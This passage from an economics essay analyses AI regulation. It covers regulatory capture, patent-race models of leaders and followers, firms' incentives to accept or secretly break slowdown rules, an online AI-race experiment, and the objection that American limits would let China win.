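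This is good evidence, though not proof, that the rules followed business interests. States with long rail hauls may also have been large and thinly populated, which could itself be a reason to allow heavier loads. The link with road quality suggests that legislators also cared about damage to the highways, although for six-wheel trucks the link is too weak to rule out chance.

The railroads also had an easier choice than AI companies do, because limits on trucks cost them nothing. A closer parallel is the *Pennington* case in American mining, which Salop and Scheffman take from the economist Oliver Williamson. An industry-wide wage agreement raised every employer's costs, but it hurt the dominant firms less than it hurt their smaller competitors, because the dominant firms relied more on machinery and less on labour.

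### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule that protects large firms is easier to pass when it also has a respectable public purpose. Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would manage to remove them. He compared this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their competition. In Yandle's account, the Baptists are sincere and the public's concern about alcohol is real.

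In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about AI, warning of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (Fortune, 2023). In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to technology startups. In July 2026 Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, discussed the growing push to restrict open models and what would happen if a handful of frontier laboratories dominated the industry. Horowitz regards open-source AI as critical for both competition and security.

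Sacks was more direct, accusing Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he called the agency Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. The columnist who reported this in Fortune (2026) disagreed, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic.

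Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who used to lead AI research at Meta, accused Amodei in November of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He added that Amodei's aim was to stay in control. Less than two months earlier, LeCun had called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Yandle's terms, the first accusation makes Amodei a bootlegger and the second a Baptist. One person can be both, but evidence that Amodei is wrong about the danger is not evidence that he is faking his concern.

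Even an investor in Anthropic, Joe Lonsdale, warned in September that the rules the company favours could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning carries some weight because he would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) also declined to take the executives' warnings at face value, complaining that the executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent.

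### A truce between companies that cannot afford to compete

The writer Cory Doctorow gives a different commercial reason for wanting a limit in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). Customers can easily switch from one chatbot to another, so each company must keep paying for new models to keep them, and never gets to profit from the last one. An agreement to stop competing would break antitrust law and leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow puts only four months behind. In his view, warnings about superintelligence could solve both problems by persuading the government to approve a truce and ban the open models.

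This is a prisoner's dilemma about money. Suppose that two firms share a market worth 10, and that a new model costs 4 to build. If neither builds one, each earns 5. If only one does, it takes the whole market and earns 6, while the other earns nothing. If both do, each earns 1. Each firm earns more by building, regardless of what the other does, but both would prefer a law that stopped them, because each would then earn 5 instead of 1.

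The firms in this example want a common limit even though there is no danger. Their request is therefore weak evidence of whether they fear a catastrophe, since the models of shared danger predict the same request. If the danger is real, the public gains from the limit, but if Doctorow is right, customers lose the better AI models that competition would have given them.

A weak point in Doctorow's explanation is that a halt to new models would not stop the companies from competing on price. If customers can switch easily and nobody can offer a better model, price competition might even get worse. The truce would be profitable only if the companies saved more on development than they lost to price competition, and only if something kept cheap open-weight models out of the market.

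The leading companies have not asked for an outright ban on those models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop them, but did not support a blanket ban. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI signed an open letter defending open-weight models. But critics can point to Dean Ball, a policy leader at OpenAI, who expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on people who use Chinese models. Newcomer wondered whether he also wanted this to happen. That risk would raise costs for companies using the models even without a ban.

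### Whom the rules would burden

Defenders of the proposed rules usually answer the charge of regulatory capture by saying that small firms would be exempt. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that the plans of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all concern a small class of the most powerful models. Anthropic's framework would normally exempt a firm with $100 million in revenue, but the burden would still be unequal among the firms it covers. If compliance cost $20 million, a company at the threshold of $500 million in AI revenue would spend 4% of that revenue, a hundred times the share spent by a company with $50 billion.

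Politics may also make the exemption likely, whatever the leading firms want. Stigler found that small firms often have more influence over regulation than over an open market. When the government first handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest received 3.8%.

Startups are not the leaders' most pressing competitors. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes pressure on the leading laboratories' prices from Meta, SpaceX and China's Moonshot. At least Meta and SpaceX can easily afford a $20 million compliance bill. Fixed costs would therefore do little to hold back the rivals that matter most, which weakens Sacks's version of the charge.

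The critics have a better argument about the content of the standards. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, and that developers of advanced models be required to protect their weights from theft. A company that runs its models on its own servers can withdraw one at any time, but a company that has published its weights cannot, as Amodei told Congress in 2023. A duty to be able to withdraw models would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, whatever the size of the company.

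But the main safety objection to releasing a model openly is also that its developer cannot withdraw it, which matters a great deal if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The same requirement would protect the public and shut out a competitor, and whether it is justified depends on how dangerous the models are. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block a release to four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add safeguards against political favouritism. That power is narrower than the general control over entry that Stigler described.

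Other proposals, such as OpenAI's ceilings, would burden the leader more than its rivals. A company that only wanted to keep competitors out would have little reason to back such ceilings unless it expected them to rise too quickly to matter.

### Selfish motives and weak rules

A rule may be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it. If a selfish motive were enough to condemn a proposal, it would also condemn much of the opposition. Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter in defence of open-weight models, and all three probably expect such models to increase demand for what they sell or invest in, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubted Andreessen's concern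 for small companies because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. LeCun chairs an AI company, and Reid Hoffman, who publicly defended Anthropic against Sacks, is a partner in a firm that has invested in Anthropic.

Companies' motives are still a good reason to read the details of their proposals closely, and can also lead them to seek rules that are too weak. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI's calls for regulation tended to apply to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, and so left out everything the company was already selling. She thinks companies support limited measures to head off bolder ones.

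Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies influence governments and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Sacks and other opponents of new rules use much the same arguments. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe how companies can capture a government by bringing it jobs and exports in return for light regulation, with Ireland as their example. Companies and officials who oppose regulation can therefore be involved in capture too.

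### Telling capture from sincere support

A firm's support for a rule that would help it against its rivals is weak evidence of its motives, because sincere and selfish firms would both support such a rule. Its support is much better evidence of sincerity if the rule would burden it more than its rivals.

Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or to care only about excluding competitors. Suppose also that a sincere firm would back a costly rule 80% of the time, and a selfish one 10% of the time. If the firm backs the rule, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If both kinds of firm would back the rule 80% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

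A firm risks little, however, by endorsing a rule that has no chance of becoming law. A selfish firm might then endorse it 60% of the time for the good publicity, and an endorsement would raise the probability that the firm is sincere only to 57%. What a firm does when a bill is close to passing is more informative. California's SB 1047 would have placed documentation and review duties on only the largest AI companies, and large parts of the technology industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute. We would expect this if firms lobby selfishly, since the bill would have burdened large firms and spared small ones. A large developer that worked to pass such a bill would give much stronger evidence of sincerity than one that published an essay.

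Another test is whether a firm's preferences change with its position in the race. A leader might support equal delays because they preserve its lead, then prefer a threshold rule once it has fallen behind. If its real concern is safety, its preferences should depend much less on its rank.

Stigler suggested a further test when he asked why the oil industry wanted quotas. He argued that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply and let the government keep the revenue, so the choice of quotas counted against the official explanation. Similarly, the government could pay for tests of smaller developers' AI models, which would keep the safety benefit and remove most of the barrier to entry. A company that wants testing for safety has no reason to object to this, so an objection would suggest that it wants the barrier.

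## What firms behind the frontier gain and lose from rules

Arguments about regulatory capture are mostly about the leading firms, but Meta, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Mistral also have to decide which rules to support. A catastrophe would ruin them as surely as it would the leader, but their commercial interests differ and depend on how far behind they are. A close follower can still win the race, so a rule that holds the leader back gives it time to catch up. A distant follower will probably lose under any rule, so it has more reason to care about exemptions, access to customers and whether its competitors face the same obligations.

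### Why distant followers give up

In the 1980s, economists studying patent races worked out why a firm might stop racing. In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed gets most of the profit. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compared this to a running race in which running is painful, and more so at higher speeds. A runner who starts well behind may decide the effort is pointless, and the leader can then win without running especially fast.

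*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models this idea formally. Two firms take turns moving towards a finishing line, and the first to reach it wins a prize. At each turn, a firm chooses how much to spend on progress, and it cannot recover that money.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each firm, and covering a distance *d* in one turn costs *d*². Neither firm would pay to cover more than 10 units in a single turn. If A is 8 units from the line and B is 12, A can finish at once for 64 and keep 36, while B would have to spend 144. If B only moved closer, A would finish at its next turn and B would have wasted its money. B therefore spends nothing, so A can take its time and finish in two turns of 4 units each, for a total of 32.

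If B is only 9 units from the line, it can also afford to finish in one turn. Whichever firm moves first then finishes immediately. If A moves first, it has to pay the full 64, so a close follower makes the leader spend more even when the follower loses.

In the model, whether a follower gives up depends not only on distance but also on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. If the prize were worth 225 to B, B could afford to cover 15 units in one turn and would be back in the race from 12 units away. A very rich or determined company can therefore be some way behind and still count as a close follower.

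The follower gives up completely because the model has no uncertainty. When Harris and Vickers (1987) added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty*, they found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In a related model in Vickers's thesis, effort falls sharply once one firm is ahead, but both firms keep making some effort until the end.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a follower's decision to stay in a race can depend on whether it can jump ahead. In the paper's simplest model, firms gain knowledge at a steady rate and the market cannot support two of them. A firm that starts even slightly earlier always knows more, so its rival drops out at once, even though the rival might, with luck, have made the discovery first. When research has two stages, a follower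 that might complete the first stage before the leader may stay in the race, because that breakthrough would make it the favourite.

Trailing AI companies seem able to overtake those ahead of them, as Google's jump up the rankings in September suggests. A company a few months behind therefore has good reason to keep racing.

The theory has mixed support. Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, found discouragement in several kinds of contest that unfold over time, including races and tugs-of-war. *To Fight or to Give Up?* found it in contests with a fixed deadline too, where effort collapses soon after one player takes the lead. But Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, concluded that the effect has no robust theoretical basis in static contests, where players choose their effort only once. Discouragement may therefore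 require competitors who can watch and respond to one another, as AI companies can.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model in the laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players made the most effort when they were level. The experiments are therefore better evidence that level firms compete hard than that distant followers quit.

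### What a close follower gains from time

A close follower can have more to gain from winning than the leader does. Vickers examined two firms that sell the same product and compete to patent a cheaper way of making it. Suppose customers would pay up to 100 more than the leader's unit cost for the first unit, the price falls by 1 with each further unit sold, and the new method would cut unit cost to 10 below the leader's current cost. If the follower's unit cost is 10 higher than the leader's, winning rather than losing is worth 1,056 to the follower and 978 to the leader. If it is 30 higher, winning is worth 1,500 to the follower and 1,600 to the leader, so the leader has more to gain.

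This result assumes that each firm decides how much to sell and lets the market set the price. If firms compete directly on price, the leader always has at least as much to gain as its followers. AI companies do compete on price, so it is uncertain whether close followers have more to gain than the leader.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* what a close follower gains when the leader is willing to wait. In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Catastrophe is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and the danger depends on how far ahead it is. In one equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety knowledge. The follower draws level with the leader,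 and its own progress adds no danger while it is behind.

When the danger is moderate, the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do the same after catching up. In a numerical example from the paper, if the follower would instead keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. A close follower therefore has a reason to accept a rule that will bind it later. Without one, the leader may not believe that the follower will ever slow down, and would then have no reason to let it catch up. If the danger is high enough, the leader does better to slow down for a while even if the follower never will.

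### A race between three firms

Gan's contest formula, with its κ of 0.075 a month, can be used to compare how different rules affect a leader, a close follower and a distant follower. If the close follower would finish 12 months after the leader and the distant follower 36 months after the leader, the formula gives the leader a weight of 1, the close follower e^(−0.9) = 0.407 and the distant follower e^(−2.7) = 0.067. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.474, gives their chances of winning the prize as 68%, 28% and 5%.

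Suppose a rule causes a six-month delay. An equal-delay rule delays all three firms. A threshold rule delays only the leader, if the followers can copy its safeguards by the time they reach the threshold. A fixed-cost rule delays only the followers, if the leader can pay for compliance without taking staff or computing power away from research.

| Chance of winning the prize | Leader | Close follower | Distant follower |
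|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 68% | 28% | 5% |
| Equal-delay rule | 68% | 28% | 5% |
| Threshold rule | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Fixed-cost rule | 77% | 20% | 3% |

These numbers are an illustration, since nobody knows when any firm will finish or how much an early finish is worth.

A firm may accept a lower chance of winning if the rule makes a catastrophe less likely. Ignoring discounting and the value of not winning, its payoff is the probability of survival multiplied by its chance of the prize. If survival starts at 60%, the leader's payoff is 0.6 × 0.679 = 0.407. Under the threshold rule its chance of winning is 0.574, so survival has to reach 0.407 / 0.574, or about 71%, before it will agree. Both followers accept the fixed-cost rule only if survival reaches about 83%. All three firms accept an equal-delay rule that raises survival at all. (With Gan's discount rate, a six-month wait costs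 about 1.5% of the payoff, so survival would have to rise from 60% to about 61%.)

The same calculation shows how readily a firm might support a bad rule. The followers would gain from the threshold rule even if it reduced survival from 60% to 46%, and the leader would gain from the fixed-cost rule even if it reduced survival to 54%.

Greater safety cannot compensate firms for a rule that disadvantages them if they think the danger is small. To accept the fixed-cost rule, the followers need the chance of survival to rise by 39% of its starting value. If it starts at 75%, it would have to reach 104%, so no safety improvement would be enough. The leader cannot accept the threshold rule if the chance of survival starts above about 85%. Executives who think a catastrophe is unlikely will therefore judge an unequal rule mostly by how it affects their firm's rank.

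The case for each rule also depends on which firms create the danger. In Gan's model every firm adds to it, so slowing the two followers makes everyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model only the most capable firm does. Slowing the others would then leave the chance of survival at 60%, and the followers would have no reason to accept the fixed-cost rule. A threshold rule looks better on this assumption because it slows the most capable firm.

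The results also depend on κ, which measures how much finishing early matters. If it mattered twice as much, the followers would reject the fixed-cost rule even if that rule removed all danger, while the leader would accept the threshold rule if it raised the chance of survival to 73%. If finishing early mattered half as much, the leader would accept a 67% chance of survival and the followers 68%.

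Under other standard contest formulas, as Gan notes, equal delays would change the odds. Suppose two firms will finish in 18 and 30 months, and their chances of winning are inversely proportional to those times. The leader then wins 62.5% of the time. If both take 12 months longer, its chance falls to 58%, because a 12-month lead is smaller in proportion to a longer race. A leader that sees the race this way would want something in return for accepting even an equal delay.

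A distant follower would gain most from a rule that required firms to share their discoveries. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every firm immediately publishes what it learns about building more capable systems. No firm can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In the three-firm example, each firm's chance of winning would become one third. This is seven times the distant follower's previous chance. The close follower's chance would rise only slightly, and by less than under the threshold rule. The leader's chance would halve, and its payoff would drop from 0.407 to 0.333 even if the rule removed all danger, so it would refuse. Gan also points out that published findings would reach foreign rivals.

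### What a distant follower has to protect

In the three-firm example, a firm that loses the race gets nothing. But a company can lose and still have a valuable business, which matters most to a distant follower. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times the business that each surviving firm keeps. If that business is worth 1 and the leader has a 0.679 chance of winning, the leader's stake is 3 × 0.679 + 1 = 3.04. The close follower's stake is 1.83 and the distant follower's is 1.14. The chance of winning the prize makes up 67% of the leader's stake, 45% of the close follower's and 12% of the distant follower's.

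A six-month delay is as bad for the distant follower as losing 4% of its business, so it would accept the delay to avoid losing a tenth of its business. It would give up all hope of the prize to save 14% of its business. The close follower would rather lose a tenth of its business than be delayed six months, because the delay is as bad for it as losing 23%.

This changes what the distant follower needs to accept a fixed-cost rule. If its business is unharmed, it accepts the rule when the chance of survival rises from 60% to 62%, while the close follower needs 69%. If the distant follower also loses a tenth of its business to compliance, it needs 68%. It can easily accept a slower race, provided that the rule does not make its products much more expensive or keep them off the market.

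Exemptions for small firms protect only some of the developers far behind the frontier. The exemption in Anthropic's framework could help a startup, but presumably not Amazon, which is behind but large. A company like Amazon would gain more from an exemption based on how capable its models are. If it cannot get one, it should at least want the leaders to face the same tests, fees and waiting times.

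A rule that adds fixed costs could also drive a trailing company out of the race. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studied a contest in which each player has to keep paying to stay in. The follower drops out when the gap becomes too wide, and sooner if the cost of staying in is high compared with the prize.

A distant follower may still gain from a limit on the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's current profit falls when its rival becomes more capable. In their numerical examples, an increase of 0.1 in the leader's capability reduces the follower's profit by about 10%. If the leader has to wait, the follower's existing products stay competitive for longer, even if the follower never catches up.

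### Why a follower may break a rule it wanted

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that benefits from a rule may benefit more from breaking it while everyone else obeys. Suppose an equal-delay rule has raised the chance of survival to 70%, and one of the three firms secretly skips its six-month delay. This raises the firm's chance of winning the prize but lowers the chance of survival. The table shows how far the chance of survival could fall before cheating no longer benefited the firm.

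| | Leader | Close follower | Distant follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize if it obeys | 68% | 28% | 5% |
| Chance of the prize if it alone cheats | 77% | 37% | 7% |
| Lowest survival at which cheating pays, counting only the prize | 62% | 52% | 46% |
| Lowest survival at which cheating pays, counting its business too | 64% | 60% | 66% |

If firms consider only the prize, the one furthest behind will accept the most danger to gain six months. Once they also consider the businesses they could lose, the close follower is the most tempted to cheat and the distant follower the least. The close follower has a real chance of winning and less to lose than the leader, while the distant follower would be risking a secure business to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points.

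The penalties needed to prevent cheating follow the same order. Leaving aside the extra danger, a fine that violators always paid would have to exceed 29% of the value of the close follower's business, 27% of the leader's and 7% of the distant follower's.

Liu's model gives another reason to watch followers. Players choose between steady progress and a risky method that may move them far forward or back. A follower that is still in the contest always chooses the risky method, however poor its average result. This is the "Hail Mary pass" of the title, the long, desperate throw a losing team makes at the end of an American football game. Suppose a firm is two steps behind with one turn left, and steady progress moves each firm one step. The follower is certain to lose if it plays safe. A gamble with a 10% chance of gaining four steps and a 90% chance of losing two has an average result of −1.4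 steps, but it gives the follower a 10% chance of winning.

The leader in Liu's model avoids the risky method if its average result is worse than steady progress. If the average result is slightly better, the leader uses the method only when the follower is close to dropping out, hoping to make it quit. The risky method endangers nobody else, so the model is not evidence that followers neglect safety. But breaking a rule is a similar bet, with a likely penalty and a small chance of taking the lead.

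Secrecy makes the bet more attractive. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower can overtake a leader who learns of its research only after a delay. As the delay approaches zero, the slightest lead is again enough to make the follower drop out. A close follower may therefore want limits on everyone but object to inspections that would reveal its progress to the leader. Inspectors who reported to the government and kept the details from competitors would meet this objection.

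### An experiment on falling behind

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested whether people take more risks when they fall behind in an AI race. Volunteers recruited online each played a company racing against one other, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

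Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Players also earned more in each round by choosing unsafe development, whatever the opponent did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

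The design grew out of a mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated players copy whichever strategies earn the most. When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast and the race is short, unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk of a setback is above about 78%, even though everyone would be better off playing safe once the risk is above 33%. Regulation is therefore useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range it would sacrifice worthwhile speed, and above it players learn to be safe without regulation.

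Both of the experiment's preregistered hypotheses failed. The researchers expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was almost no difference. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. In one of their two fullest statistical models, each step ahead reduced a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third, but only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. The result was barely statistically significant in that model (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and not significant in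 the other (p = 0.113).

Other results suggest the opposite. Players who had just made an unsafe choice behaved slightly more unsafely when they were ahead. Simpler models that averaged over all situations also linked being ahead to more unsafe behaviour, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance. Winners also chose unsafe development more often than losers, perhaps only because it was faster.

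Players responded more clearly to what their opponents did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled after an opponent had done so. This finding was exploratory too, and it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had originally planned. If the pattern holds for companies, a follower that sees the leader breaking a rule may soon break it as well.

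The game also limited setbacks to players who won or tied, so those who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk. AI companies do not have this reason to be reckless, because the hazard is shared and a follower would suffer from any catastrophe it caused. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes AI companies less careful. The argument that close followers are the most tempted to cheat rests mainly on the theoretical models.

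If those models are right, inspectors would have to visit the companies a year or so behind as well as the leader, because the companies behind have the most to gain from a few secret months of work. This would be true even if a threshold rule limited only the most capable systems.

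## The objection that slowing down lets China win

The three-firm race assumed that one law applied to every firm, but Chinese developers are not subject to American law. The China objection is that, because of this, rules slowing American firms would let Chinese developers take the lead. If the objection is right, a limit that would suit every American firm in a purely domestic race could leave them all worse off once Chinese developers compete too.

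### What its holders fear

President Trump made this objection on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said that America was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted the laboratories held accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reports Johnson's and Bessent's remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

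These statements reflect a fear that a lead in AI could become permanent military and economic power. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many American officials came to believe after 2022 that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". On this view, a country that loses the race cannot catch up later, so even a small increase in the risk of losing is a serious argument against a safety measure.

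Amodei shares much of this fear, although he wants development to slow down. In 2023 he told Congress that a pause in American development would hand the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In his September essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what would happen if China and other adversaries did not slow down. In December he said that America should not pause alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

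### Why a domestic law may not be enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for racing made both firms pace. If firm B is Chinese, an American penalty applies only to firm A. A paces to avoid the penalty while B keeps racing, so the payoffs change from 2 each to 1 for A and 4 for B. The American government can keep B's products out of the American market, but it cannot stop B from developing them.

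If B instead has the payoffs of the coordination game, then once the law makes A pace, B does best to pace too, and both get 4. The objection therefore assumes that China would rather lead alone than slow down together with America.

The objection also depends on the length of the American lead. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, America would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it, which would leave "no options". By the same reasoning, a country six months ahead would lose its whole lead if it delayed for six months.

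In 2023 the newsletter Navigating AI Risks answered this objection by saying that America's lead looked large enough to allow for safety rules even if they held back innovation. That answer is less convincing now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some people who want a much longer slowdown than Amodei wants also accept this. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause first and try to negotiate with China. If that failed, he would have America develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

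### Adding a foreign lab to the race

Suppose a foreign lab that is not bound by American rules competes with the leader, the close follower and the distant follower. As before, the close follower will finish 12 months after the leader, and the distant follower 36 months after. The foreign lab will finish 6 months after the leader. In Gan's contest formula, the foreign lab has a weight of e^(−0.45) = 0.638, and the American firms have a combined weight of 1.474. The foreign lab's chance of winning the prize is therefore 0.638 / 2.111, or 30%.

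An equal-delay rule now holds the American firms back by six months. Their combined weight falls to 0.940 while the foreign lab's stays the same, so the foreign lab's chance of winning rises to 40%, equal to the leader's.

This assumes that the foreign lab carries on as before. An American delay might slow it too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and depend partly on American technology. Pass-through is the share of a delay in American progress that also delays Chinese progress. If half of the six months passes through, the foreign lab finishes three months later, and its chance is 35%. If all six months pass through, its chance stays at 30%.

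The last column of the table shows how high the rule would have to raise the chance of survival for the American firms to accept it, assuming that chance starts at 60% and the firms care only about the prize.

| Six-month delay for American firms | Foreign lab's chance | Leader's chance | Close follower's chance | Survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 47% | 19% | – |
| No pass-through | 40% | 40% | 16% | 70% |
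| Half passes through | 35% | 44% | 18% | 65% |
| All passes through | 30% | 47% | 19% | 60% |

Without the foreign lab, all three firms accepted any equal delay that improved survival. With the foreign lab, a rule that raised survival to 68% would be worth accepting if half of the delay passed through to that lab, but not if none did. Only the part of the delay that does not pass through helps the foreign lab, so a year's delay with half pass-through has the same effect on its chance of winning as a six-month delay with none.

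Pass-through matters even to people who see a Chinese victory as a disaster. Suppose a government values a safe American victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Without any pass-through, a government that values a safe Chinese victory at one half would accept the delay once survival reaches 64%. If it values a Chinese victory at −1, worse than the catastrophe, survival would have to reach 124%, which is impossible. With half pass-through, even this government would accept the delay if survival reached 80%.

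The lengths of the lead and the delay also matter. If the foreign lab were two years behind, a six-month delay with no pass-through would raise its chance only from 10% to 15%. With the original six-month gap, a one-year delay would raise it to 52% and a two-year delay to 72%. Amodei hopes that a global pause would give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. If America alone paused for that long, and little of the delay passed through, the foreign lab would become the favourite.

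Like the earlier ones, these percentages are only illustrative. They measure the chance of winning a commercial prize, not of arriving first or dominating the world. If finishing early mattered twice as much, as it might in a contest for military power, a six-month delay with no pass-through would raise the foreign lab's chance from 26% to 46%.

### Whether slowing down alone makes anyone safer

The calculation also assumes that an American delay lowers the danger, which may not be true if the foreign lab keeps racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable developer creates danger. If that held here, further American delay would add no safety once the foreign lab took the lead.

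In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries and tests two domestic rules for the leader, a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag in the models used for research. Both rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but they raise the worldwide probability of one when the follower is racing. They slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. This is a serious point in favour of the objection, because a unilateral rule could fail even when judged on safety.

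The same model also gives a reason to expect some pass-through. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries, so if the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb as it catches up. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If it would otherwise have reached that level in six months, the leader's year-long halt delays it by six months, a pass-through of one half.

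Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario and derived the 81% from them, so none of these numbers is a measurement of China. They also depend heavily on computing power, and a follower with as much as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Many safety rules would cause almost no delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If a rule lengthened an 18-month project by 2%, or about 11 days, the foreign lab's chance in the example would rise from 30.2% to 30.8% even with no pass-through. A 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes would raise it to 35%. The objection therefore has little force against disclosure and testing rules, and much more against rules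 meant to slow development.

### Whether China is in the same race

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei largely asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these factors, nobody should assume that America would still control it.

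China's published plans give some support to this doubt. Transformer notes that the country's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, focuses on spreading applications through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

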